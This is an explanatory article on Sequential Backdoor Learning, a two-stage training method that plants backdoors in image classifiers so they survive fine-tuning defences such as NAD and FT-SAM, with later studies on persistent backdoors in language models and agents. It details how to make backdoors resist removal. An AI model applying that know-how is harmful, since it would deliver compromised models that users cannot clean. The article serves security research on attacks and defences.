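# Sequential Backdoor Learning: training backdoors that survive fine-tuning

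## What is a backdoor, and why does fine-tuning usually remove it?

Sequential Backdoor Learning (SBL) is an attack on image classifiers that trains a hidden behaviour into a neural network in two stages, so that the usual remedy, fine-tuning on clean data, fails to remove it. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method at ECCV, a computer vision conference. Fine-tuning was used against backdoors before SBL, and when it works, it does so because neural networks can lose previously learned behaviour when trained on new data.

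A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a backdoor into a classifier of American street signs. The network classified ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classified stop signs with a yellow Post-it note on them as speed limit signs. The note is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the output the attacker wants.

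To plant a backdoor, the attacker copies the trigger onto a fraction of the training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned images. Doing this in a single run is called conventional backdoor learning (CBL), and it is the baseline against which Pham and colleagues compare SBL. The attacker wants the network $f$ to satisfy both $f(x)=y$ and $f(T(x))=y_t$, where $x$ is an image with true label $y$, $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the target class.

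Researchers evaluate backdoors with two percentages. Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Evaluations usually exclude images that already belong to that class, since a model without a backdoor would also assign them to it. Neither figure means much alone, because a defence that ruined the network would also lower the ASR.

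### What the attacker and the user control

Pham and colleagues assume a strong attacker who designs the trigger, poisons the data, sets the training schedule and delivers the finished model. This is realistic enough, since training a large network is expensive and people pay a service to do it or download a model from a public repository. In Gu and colleagues' version, the user tests the delivered network on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target. A backdoored network passes this test because none of the held-out images contains the trigger.

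The user has the model's weights and a small clean dataset, mostly 2% to 5% the size of the training set in the experiments below, but does not know the trigger or even whether a backdoor exists. Fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train the delivered model on the clean images, is an attractive defence because it does not require this knowledge and because many users would do it anyway to adapt the model to their own task.

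Much of the literature assumes a weaker attacker, who can only add poisoned images to a dataset that someone else trains on. SBL needs an attacker who runs the training, because it adds a second training stage.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of learned behaviour when a network trains further on other data. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that it happens because training on task B changes weights that matter for task A. Researchers in continual learning, who want networks to learn new tasks without losing old ones, treat this as a defect, but a user who suspects that a model has a backdoor can exploit it by fine-tuning the model to try to remove the backdoor.

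Let task A be the poisoned mixture and task B the clean images alone. During task B, the loss, the number that training reduces, depends only on the network's answers to clean images, so it neither rewards nor penalizes responding to the trigger. The weights can drift in any direction that keeps the clean answers right, and some of those directions break the backdoor. Because this forgetting is a side effect of changes to the weights, a model whose weights hardly change will forget little of the backdoor.

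Fine-tuning can also remove useful skills. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) warned in *Neural Attention Distillation* that a network can overfit a small clean dataset and lose much of its accuracy on other data.

To show how fine-tuning removes a backdoor, Pham and colleagues tested networks along the straight line from a conventionally backdoored network's weights, $\theta_B$, to its weights after fine-tuning, $\theta_F$. The weights at each point were $(1-t)\theta_B + t\theta_F$, for $t$ from 0 to 1. They used a small coloured square as the trigger, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). As $t$ increased, the loss on triggered images rose and the ASR fell to nearly zero. Loss and accuracy on clean images stayed steady, so a user who can measure only those would see almost no change.

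### Flat and sharp regions

The line between two networks is a slice through the loss landscape, where each possible setting of the weights is a point and the loss at that point is its height. Real landscapes have millions of dimensions, but we can still describe them in terms of valleys and slopes. A backdoored model has two landscapes over the same weights, one for clean images and one for triggered images. It starts at a point where both are low, but fine-tuning follows the slope of only the clean landscape.

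A flat region is a set of neighbouring weight settings over which the loss changes little. In a sharp region, a short step in the wrong direction raises the loss a lot. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the distinction into a training method, SAM for short. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low loss $L(w)$. SAM instead solves

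$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a displacement of the weights and $\rho$ is the largest displacement allowed. In words: find weights such that even the worst point within distance $\rho$ has a low loss. Foret and colleagues define sharpness as the gap between that worst loss and the loss at $w$ itself, so the objective penalises height and sharpness together. (Their full version adds a standard penalty on large weights.)

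Finding the true worst point would require a search at every step, so SAM approximates it. It computes the gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase in the loss, and moves a distance $\rho$ along it. It then computes the gradient at this new point and uses it to update the original weights. Each update therefore requires two gradient computations instead of one. SAM was designed to improve accuracy on unseen images, not security. In one CIFAR-10 configuration, it cut a standard network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

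Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, tracked the curvature of the loss while training a benign network and networks with four different backdoors on CIFAR-10. The backdoored networks ended in clearly sharper minima, which they attribute to having to fit two data distributions at once. Their theorem compares only upper bounds on curvature, which allow a sharper minimum but don't guarantee one, so the evidence is mainly the measurements. If the pattern is general, a defender could remove backdoors by moving the model towards flatter minima. However, nobody had tried to make these backdoors flat, whereas SBL's first stage trains the backdoor with SAM, which seeks flat minima.

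### Three fine-tuning defences

The early evidence on retraining was mixed. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored American sign classifier on Swedish signs and found that it still performed about 25% worse, on average, when the trigger was present. A year later, *Fine-Pruning* (2018) tested fine-tuning as a defence, both alone and after pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. The combination removed most backdoors that had a target class. It also cut the success rate of a backdoor that only aimed to make a traffic-sign network err from 99% to 29%. When the attacker had anticipated the pruning, fine-tuning alone did about as well as the combination.

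Plain fine-tuning keeps the ordinary loss and changes only the data. Its main setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Pham and colleagues found that a lower rate preserved clean accuracy better but did not reliably remove conventional backdoors, while a higher rate removed them but lost some accuracy.

Neural attention distillation (NAD), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses fine-tuning twice. The user first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original, with its backdoor intact, is the student. It trains on the same clean images, but its loss has an extra term:

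$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{classification}} + \beta \sum_{l} \text{distance}(\text{teacher's map}_l,\ \text{student's map}_l)$$

The attention maps show where in the image a layer $l$ responds strongly. For each position, the method sums the squared activations across the layer's channels, then normalises the result. Matching the teacher's maps should shift the student's responses away from the trigger and towards the features that matter for clean images.

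Li and colleagues tried this against six attacks, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The average ASR was 99.04% before any defence, 37.36% after plain fine-tuning and 7.22% after NAD. Both defences reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount, just under three points. The comparison somewhat favours NAD, because they chose $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a user who does not know the attack cannot do.

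Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied why plain fine-tuning falls short. They tested the Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a whole picture mixed faintly into the image. After they fine-tuned the backdoored network for 100 passes over a 5% clean set, the ASR had fallen only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The weights had barely moved because the model already fitted the clean images, which made the gradients tiny. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons behind the backdoor than for the rest. Those neurons, which the researchers identified by how much the trigger changes their activation, tend to have unusually large weights.

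Their defence, FT-SAM, fine-tunes with an adaptive form of SAM. The constraint on the displacement becomes $\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho$, where $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. This lets large weights move further than small ones, so the displacement falls mostly on neurons with large weights, and training shrinks those weights. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 5% clean data, the average ASR was 38.81% after plain fine-tuning, 23.69% after NAD and 2.47% after FT-SAM.

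Almost none of the ten attacks had a success rate close to those averages. Plain fine-tuning left five below 11% and four above 65%. The simple BadNets patch fell to 1.70%, while SSBA, which gives every image its own trigger, stayed at 90.04%. Fine-tuning usually removes the classic backdoors but often leaves the harder ones in place.

### How far the defences can be trusted

Fine-tuning also tends to fail when only a small share of the original training images was poisoned. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, varied this share between 0.5% and 20% on CIFAR-10. For most attacks, plain fine-tuning worked when at least 10% of the images were poisoned and failed at 5% or less. At 1%, the BadNets backdoor still had an ASR of 99.83% after fine-tuning. Their plots of the network's internal features suggest a reason. When many images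 are poisoned, the network represents triggered inputs as a separate cluster, which retraining can detach from the target class, but when few are, it mixes them in with genuine members of that class.

More recent work shows that the effect of fine-tuning can vary widely between setups. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned BadNets models in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, and models of their own. The remaining ASR averaged 1.5% for the benchmark models and 37% for their own. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor (ASR of 5% or less) in all 11 benchmark runs but in only 1 of the 8 runs on their own models. NAD showed a similar gap. The benchmark models had 10% poisoned data and the others had 5%, which fits what Min and colleagues saw, but the architectures also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

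Min and colleagues addressed the low-poisoning problem with feature shift tuning (FST), which forces the network's features to change, something plain fine-tuning does not guarantee. FST resets the final layer, the linear classifier that turns features into class scores, to random weights. It then trains the whole network on clean images while adding $\alpha\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ to the loss, where $w$ and $w^{\text{ori}}$ are the new and original classifier weights, $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is their inner product and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Throughout training, $w$ is kept the same length as $w^{\text{ori}}$. The penalty pushes the classifier away from its original, compromised weights, so the features must also shift for the network to classify clean images correctly. At poisoning rates of 5% and below on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 0.52% after FST, compared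 with 22.09% after a simplified FT-SAM.

FST still did well in May 2026, when Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, ran it against seven older attacks and a new one of their own, the density-aware sample-specific attack. The clean set was 2% of the size of the poisoned one. They write that "every other attack collapses to single-digit ASR under FST", which is nearly right. Their tables hold three exceptions:

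- WaveAttack, at 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, kept 13.8%, and the defence also cut that model's clean accuracy from 89.1% to 74.1%.
- LIRA, which appears only in the appendix, kept 10.66% on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset.
- LIRA also kept 18.64% on GTSRB, but the table gives that model a clean accuracy of 8.14% before any defence, so either the figure is a misprint or the model never worked.

The success is specific to FST. On GTSRB with 5% of the data poisoned, two simpler fine-tuning variants left SSBA at about 90%. It is also not certain exactly what Wang and colleagues ran, because their appendix describes FST as a sparse update weighted by Fisher information, which is not the method Min and colleagues defined.

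Wang and colleagues' own attack kept an ASR of between 31.5% and 100% after FST. Its triggers push images into regions where clean data are sparse, so clean images supply little gradient to correct the network there. The attacker only has to poison images and needs no control over the victim's training. SBL instead keeps existing triggers and changes the training. Wang and colleagues did not include SBL in their comparison.

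## How does Sequential Backdoor Learning make a backdoor hard to forget?

SBL treats the backdoor as an old task that the network must not forget, and the user's fine-tuning as the next task in a continual-learning sequence. The attacker loses control once the user has the model, but can simulate the clean training beforehand, using continual-learning methods developed to reduce forgetting. In their conference slides, Pham and colleagues call this "mimicking" fine-tuning defences.

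### Step 0 and Step 1

The attacker splits the training data into a mixed set $D_0$ of clean and poisoned images and a smaller set $D_1$ of only clean images. In the experiments, $D_0$ contained 85% of the data, $D_1$ contained 10%, and the remaining 5% served as the user's clean set.

Step 0 trains the network on $D_0$ to learn the ordinary task and the backdoor together. Unlike conventional backdoor learning, it uses SAM to try to reach weights, $\theta_{B_0}$, in a flat region.

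Step 1 continues from $\theta_{B_0}$ on the clean images in $D_1$, with a learning rate one tenth as large, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(D_1;\theta) + \mathcal{R}(\theta_{B_0},\theta)$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean images. The second, $\mathcal{R}$, penalizes departures from the network that Step 0 produced. The attacker delivers the resulting weights, $\theta_B$, to the user, whose fine-tuning turns them into $\theta_F$.

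If Step 1 works, $\theta_B$ fits clean images well and still responds to the trigger, so the user's training has little to correct. SBL is thus designed to create the conditions under which Zhu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning fails.

The defences in the experiments fine-tuned the model at learning rates five to ten times that of Step 1. The attacker rehearses fine-tuning at a lower rate, because rehearsing at the highest of the defences' rates can erase the backdoor before the attacker delivers the model.

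### Four versions of Step 1

Pham and colleagues tried Step 1 with four ways of handling forgetting. The simplest, called Naive, has no penalty and relies on the small learning rate and whatever flatness Step 0 achieved.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to individual weights:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_{B_0,j})^2$$

Here $F_j$ estimates how much weight $j$ matters for performance on $D_0$. It comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to each weight. The effect is like attaching a spring to every weight, with stiffer springs on the important ones. Because $D_0$ includes poisoned images, the weights that the backdoor depends on also count as important.

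Logit anchoring constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. It penalizes differences between the current network's logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) and those of the Step 0 network on the same clean image. The published formula sums plain differences, so positive and negative ones would cancel; presumably the penalty actually used squares or absolute values. The penalty includes no triggered images, so it can protect the backdoor only indirectly, by restricting how the network changes.

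A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, replaces the penalty with a rule for adjusting gradients. The attacker stores 512 examples from $D_0$. At each update, the method computes the gradient $g$ on new clean images and a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on a sample of the stored examples. If the inner product $g^\top g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero or positive, a small step that lowers the clean loss will not raise the loss on the stored examples, and training uses $g$ as it is. If the inner product is negative, the two goals conflict, and A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

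$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

For example, if a model has two weights, with $g = (3,-2)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0,1)$, the inner product is $-2$, so $\tilde g = (3,0)$ and training changes only the first weight. The memory comes from the mixed set, so most of the stored examples are probably clean, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ only partly reflects the backdoor.

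### The Taylor argument

Pham and colleagues explain in an appendix why flatness should help. They write $\mathcal{L}_0(\theta)$ for the loss on $D_0$ and call it the backdoor loss. If training moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}_0(\theta) + \Delta\theta^\top \nabla\mathcal{L}_0(\theta) + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

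where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. At a minimum the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_0$ is zero and the middle term disappears. The last term is largest when the weights move in the most sharply curved direction. The curvature in that direction is $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of $H$, so

$$\text{rise in backdoor loss} \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

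Suppose the weights move a distance of 2. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is 5, the loss can rise by up to $\tfrac12 \times 5 \times 4 = 10$. In a flatter region, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.05, it can rise by at most 0.1.

Pham and colleagues apply the bound twice. For the move from $\theta_{B_0}$ to $\theta_B$, they assume that the displacement is small because Step 1 uses a tiny learning rate, and that $\lambda_{\max}$ is near zero because Step 0 used SAM. For the move from $\theta_B$ to $\theta_F$, they argue that the model already fits clean images, so the user's gradients will be small, and that the region is still flat.

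In Step 1, EWC's penalty is a simplified version of the expansion's last term, because $F_j$ approximates the diagonal entries of $H$. A-GEM, also from Step 1, constrains the middle term, which the argument drops.

The bound comes from ordinary continual learning. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derived it for a network that learns two tasks in turn. They then trained networks on pairs of digit-recognition tasks, using for each task either a training regime that favours wide minima or one that does not. Their measure of how much the network forgot the first task came out as follows:

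| First task | Second task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Wide minima | Wide minima | 1.61 |
| Wide minima | Not favoured | 4.77 |
| Not favoured | Wide minima | 12.45 |
| Not favoured | Not favoured | 19.37 |

The training regime for the first task mattered more than the one for the second. That favours the attacker, who controls the first task while the user controls the second. However, Mirzadeh and colleagues warn that flatness alone may not minimise forgetting, because forgetting also depends on how far the weights move. They add that the bound tends to be loose in large networks, because a displacement in millions of dimensions rarely points along the sharpest direction.

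### Lines between models, and gradient norms

For their main visual evidence, Pham and colleagues repeated the straight-line test that had shown fine-tuning removing a conventional backdoor. They again used the small coloured square on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but followed two lines, from $\theta_{B_0}$ to $\theta_B$ and from $\theta_B$ to $\theta_F$. Along both, the loss on triggered images stayed low and the ASR stayed high. They had reason to expect a low-loss path from $\theta_{B_0}$ to $\theta_B$, because earlier work had found such paths between networks trained on several tasks at once and networks trained on them in sequence.

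These results are consistent with the model being stuck in a broad backdoored region, but they don't establish it. The loss can stay level along a line because the region is flat or because the two ends are close together, and Pham and colleagues do not report the distances. Each line also covers only one direction, so a defence that pushed the weights in a different direction might move the model out of the region.

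They also compared the size, or norm, of the gradients while fine-tuning SBL models and conventional ones. Early in fine-tuning, the conventional models had substantially larger gradients. This bears directly on the distance travelled. With plain gradient steps and learning rate $\eta$, the total displacement cannot exceed the sum of the individual steps:

$$\|\theta_F-\theta_B\| \le \eta\sum_t \|g_t\|$$

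If two models are trained for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, the one with smaller gradients has a lower limit on how far its weights can move. But these gradients are of the loss on clean images, so they show that Step 1 left little for clean training to change. That would be true whether or not the backdoor lies in a flat region.

### Gaps in the argument

The bound requires $\nabla\mathcal{L}_0$ to be near zero at the starting point. That assumption is reasonable at $\theta_{B_0}$, since Step 0 trained on $D_0$. It is less reasonable at $\theta_B$, where the user's fine-tuning begins, because Step 1 minimised a different loss, the loss on clean images plus a penalty. If the gradient at $\theta_B$ is not zero, the middle term of the expansion can no longer be ignored. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gradient has length 0.5 and the weights move a distance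 of 2. The middle term can then raise the loss by as much as 1, ten times the maximum increase of 0.1 in the flat case.

The small clean gradients partly fix this. One fine-tuning step changes the backdoor loss by roughly $-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_0^\top g$, so the change is tiny if $g$ is, at least at first. But this argument doesn't depend on flatness, so part of SBL's resilience could come simply from having finished the user's training in advance.

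A second problem is that the bound does not support Pham and colleagues' claim that it implies "only a tiny change in the model's parameters" during fine-tuning. The bound limits how much the loss can rise when the weights move a given distance, but it does not limit that distance. In a perfectly flat region, the weights could move a long way without raising the loss, which is why flatness is useful. The evidence that the weights move little has to come from the gradient norms.

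The name "backdoor loss" is also misleading, because $\mathcal{L}_0$ averages over both clean and poisoned images. The main experiments poisoned about a tenth of the data, so if the loss on clean images stays constant, a rise of 0.1 in the average means a rise of about 1 on the poisoned images. If the loss on poisoned images starts near zero, that rise would lower the typical probability of the target class from almost 1 to about 0.37, which might or might not be enough for the attack to succeed. A small rise in $\mathcal{L}_0$ therefore does not guarantee a working backdoor. The line plots are more informative because they show the loss on triggered images separately.

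Finally, Pham and colleagues did not measure curvature. They infer from their use of SAM that $\lambda_{\max}$ is close to zero, but measurements on networks without backdoors suggest that SAM reduces it without bringing it that low. Foret and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of about 24 after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 after SAM. *Momentum-SAM* (2024) reports 15.19 after ordinary training and 5.18 after SAM for a network trained on CIFAR-100. With the invented displacement of 2, eigenvalues of 1.0 and 5.18 would allow the loss to rise by about 2 and 10, respectively. SBL also uses SAM only in Step 0. Step 1 uses an ordinary optimizer, so the delivered model is flat only if it has stayed within the region that Step 0 found.

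Measuring the curvature would have been feasible. *Neurotoxin* (2022), a study of backdoors in models trained jointly by many participants, computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on the poisoned data after inserting the backdoor. The longer-lasting backdoors had smaller eigenvalues than the baseline. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) did the same for ordinary tasks in language models, estimating the Hessian from 50 training examples, and found that models forgot tasks with wide minima less. Both studies support the link between flatness and memory that SBL relies on, though neither measured an SBL model.

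### What later work on language models adds

Pham and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models for future work. Three 2026 papers have since studied why backdoors in language models survive fine-tuning. None tests SBL, but each addresses a weak point in the explanation of why SBL works.

The first question is whether SAM flattens the right directions. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) shifted the weights of backdoored language models by controlled amounts and tracked the loss on the backdoor. Conventional poisoning often left the model in a narrow, sharp basin that modest fine-tuning could move it out of. This supports SBL's premise more directly than the SBL paper's own plots do. But Zhao and colleagues argue that SAM is a poor remedy because it treats all parameters alike, whereas a backdoor typically depends on a small, highly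 sensitive subset. In a model with a billion parameters, too little of the perturbation would reach that subset.

That criticism needs qualifying, because SAM moves the weights along the gradient and so already shifts sensitive weights more than others. Only its limit on the total displacement is uniform, since it counts a change in any weight equally. Zhao and colleagues' variant uses Fisher information to allow larger perturbations in the weights that matter most to the backdoor. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, they report that it kept ASR high across three small language models and three fine-tuning tasks. The problem they describe may be milder for SBL, whose networks are far smaller.

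Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, start from the term that the SBL argument drops. They studied software-engineering agents, language models that edit and run code, with a backdoor that made the agent send out a file of credentials when it read a certain comment. For one fine-tuning step on benign data, they approximate the new backdoor loss as

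$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^\top G_{\text{cl}}$$

where $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the benign loss. Here the backdoor loss covers triggered inputs only. The equation points to two properties of the released model. Backdoor strength is high when the initial backdoor loss is low. Gradient compatibility is the component of the benign gradient along the backdoor gradient: when it is positive, benign training reinforces the backdoor at first, and when it is negative, benign training erodes it.

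In Zhan and colleagues' conventionally backdoored models, compatibility was negative at all three sizes, so the first-order term worked against the backdoor. Benign fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the 7-billion-parameter model from 100% to 20%. They then built variants that differed mainly in either strength or compatibility. When compatibility was near zero, the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. When strength was roughly constant, ASR rose with compatibility, though not at every point. A method that raised both properties before release increased the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

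Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their equation holds only locally and that the variants do not separate the two properties cleanly. The comparisons also used an earlier division of the data, in which some of the attacker's benign examples reappeared in the user's training set. Still, the results suggest another explanation of how SBL works. Step 0 may give it a strong backdoor, and Step 1 shrinks the benign gradient, which keeps compatibility close to zero whatever its sign. Pham and colleagues report neither strength nor compatibility, and an ASR of 100% at release does not measure strength, since two models can reach it with very different losses.

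In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, first released in December 2025, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) also link persistence to the direction of the gradients. They compared an ordinary trigger with one optimised to align the backdoor and clean gradients, in a model that classifies sentence sentiment. The cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.20 for the ordinary trigger and 0.60 for the aligned one. Both backdoors began with an ASR of 100%. After fine-tuning on clean sentiment data, the ASR fell to 70% for the ordinary trigger and stayed at 100% for the aligned one.

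Cui and colleagues also tested a third trigger, optimised only for immediate success, which makes the comparison more convincing because two triggers can differ in more than alignment. Its success rate also began at 100%, but fell to 15% after fine-tuning on sentiment data and then on mathematics and programming, while the aligned trigger's rate was still 99%. Their theoretical bound contains an alignment term and a term that grows with the square of the displacement. They conclude that perfectly aligned gradients would keep the backdoor loss from rising at all, but this follows only for updates small enough that the alignment term outweighs the squared one.

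In their experiments on a larger model, the aligned backdoor's ASR fell to 67% when the second round contained only mathematics and programming, which the attacker had not prepared for. It stayed at 100% when the user also replayed clean sentiment data, a standard protection against forgetting. SBL's published tests do not cover fine-tuning only on a new task, since the rehearsal data and the user's data come from the same training set. On a new task, the clean gradients would probably be larger and the model would have to move further.

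## What did the experiments show, and which part of the method does the work?

SBL backdoors survived every fine-tuning defence almost intact on two datasets and in weakened form on a third. Pham and colleagues trained models with CBL and with SBL, ran the same defences on both, and measured how much of the backdoor was left. They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

### Set-up

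The experiments used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet-10, which has ten classes from ImageNet. Images were 32×32 pixels in the first two datasets and 64×64 in the third. The 85/10/5 split left the user with 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10, about 1,960 on GTSRB and about 500 on ImageNet-10. CBL trained on the mixed set and Step 1's clean images together, so both methods used the same training data.

Most experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and poisoned 10% of the training data. There were four triggers:

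- BadNets puts a 3×3 square of random colours in the bottom right corner.
- Blended mixes another picture, such as Hello Kitty, into the image at 20% strength.
- SIG adds a pattern of wavy stripes.
- Dynamic uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image.

Step 0 ran for 150 passes over its data at a learning rate of 0.01, and Step 1 ran for 100 passes at 0.001. Plain fine-tuning ran for 50 passes over the user's images at either 0.005 or 0.01. NAD trained the teacher and the student for 20 passes each at 0.01, and FT-SAM ran for 50 passes at 0.005.

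### CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

The table gives the ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 after each defence. The first figure in each cell is for CBL and the second is for SBL with EWC, the version of Step 1 that penalises changes to important weights.

| Trigger | Fine-tuning at 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.79 / 100 | 1.21 / 100 | 2.50 / 100 |
| Blended | 8.48 / 100 | 22.29 / 99.98 | 33.13 / 100 |
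| SIG | 0.38 / 97.96 | 0.57 / 97.61 | 0.51 / 99.28 |
| Dynamic | 6.93 / 99.94 | 5.51 / 99.94 | 13.79 / 99.85 |

A user could not have detected the SBL backdoor from clean accuracy, and would have chosen the SBL model over the conventional one on that measure, even though its backdoor survives fine-tuning. With the BadNets trigger, the SBL model started with slightly higher clean accuracy (92.09% against 91.54%) and lost 0.4 points when fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01, while the conventional model lost 2.9.

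On GTSRB, SBL with EWC kept an ASR of 100% for all four triggers under every defence. The conventional BadNets model still had an ASR of 93.31% after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.005, but only 3.09% at 0.01.

### ImageNet-10

SBL did less well on ImageNet-10, where Pham and colleagues tested three of the triggers. These are the ASRs for SBL with EWC:

| Trigger | Fine-tuning at 0.005 | Fine-tuning at 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
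|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.83 | 76.54 | 74.03 | 86.28 |
| Blended | 81.67 | 74.06 | 73.42 | 46.79 |
| SIG | 97.56 | 76.79 | 57.74 | 88.29 |

Even at the lowest figure, 46.79%, the backdoor works nearly half the time. That figure may be unreliable, though, because the logit-anchoring version of SBL has exactly the same ASR and clean accuracy in the same test, which looks like a copying error. In that test, the A-GEM version kept an ASR of 62.95% and the Naive version 36.41%.

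The defences brought the attack success rate (ASR) of every conventional backdoor on ImageNet-10 below 13%, but they also made the models much less accurate. The conventional BadNets model's clean accuracy fell from 89.65% to 51.38% after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, to 41.03% after NAD and to 37.08% after FT-SAM. Few users would keep a model with such low accuracy. The low ASRs are also weak evidence that the defences removed the backdoor itself, because a network that misclassifies most clean images will probably also fail to give many triggered images the attacker's target label.

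The small clean set, about 50 images per class, may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The user had even fewer images per class on GTSRB, where fine-tuning slightly improved the conventional BadNets model's accuracy. A few dozen images per class may be enough there because traffic signs of one type look much more alike than photographs of one kind of object.

The SBL models lost accuracy on ImageNet-10 as well. With BadNets and EWC, accuracy fell 4 points after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 and 15 points after NAD. The models' weights must therefore have moved appreciably, so the idea that Step 1 leaves the user's training almost nothing to correct fits the other two datasets better. Doubling the fine-tuning rate from 0.005 to 0.01 also lowered the backdoors' ASR by 8 to 23 points. Pham and colleagues attribute the remaining ASR to flat minima, but they did not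 run SBL without SAM on this dataset.

### SAM and Step 1 protect against different defences

They did run it on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger, and they also tried CBL with SAM. The ASRs after each defence were:

| Training | Fine-tuning at 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBL | 1.79 | 1.21 | 2.50 |
| CBL with SAM | 3.14 | 0.72 | 99.99 |
| SBL with EWC, no SAM | 40.52 | 80 | 6.13 |
| SBL with EWC and SAM | 100 | 100 | 100 |

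SAM alone protected the backdoor only from FT-SAM. Step 1 alone gave partial protection from plain fine-tuning and NAD, and almost none from FT-SAM. Combining them worked better than expected from either part alone. Under plain fine-tuning, SAM added about one point to CBL but nearly 60 points to SBL.

Pham and colleagues suggest that the attack fails without SAM because it leaves large backdoor weights, which FT-SAM is designed to shrink. The attack may succeed with SAM simply because Step 0 has already trained the network to have a low loss at the nearby points where FT-SAM computes its gradients. They set the radius of the neighbourhood to 0.05 for both attack and defence. If the defence had used a larger radius, FT-SAM might have had something to correct.

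The continual-learning method matters less than the framework's name suggests. When Pham and colleagues left out SAM, the method made a clear difference. ASR after fine-tuning at 0.01 was 23.19% for the Naive version, which uses no continual-learning method, 40.52% for EWC, 50.91% for A-GEM and 85.73% for logit anchoring. Under NAD the order changed, with EWC first at 80% and anchoring third at 58.39%, so no method was best in both tests. With SAM, however, even the Naive version kept 100% ASR under every defence on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, which left no room for EWC to improve the result.

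EWC made more difference on ImageNet-10, where it beat the Naive version in all 12 combinations of trigger and defence, by ten points on average. So SAM followed by gentle clean training was enough on the easier datasets, and EWC's penalty on changing weights became useful when fine-tuning was more disruptive.

Step 1 adds 100 passes at a low learning rate, on clean images only. Either the extra low-rate training or the restriction to clean images could shrink the gradients that the user's fine-tuning depends on. Pham and colleagues do not report a conventional run with 100 extra low-rate passes over the mixed data, which would separate the two effects. Some of the benefit they attribute to rehearsing the defence might therefore come from the extra low-rate training.

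### Step 1 has to be gentle

In another test on CIFAR-10, Pham and colleagues varied the learning rate of Step 1. At rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, the ASR was 100% both after Step 1 and after the user's fine-tuning at 0.01, with or without EWC. At a Step 1 rate of 0.01, the Naive version's ASR fell to 7.07% during Step 1.

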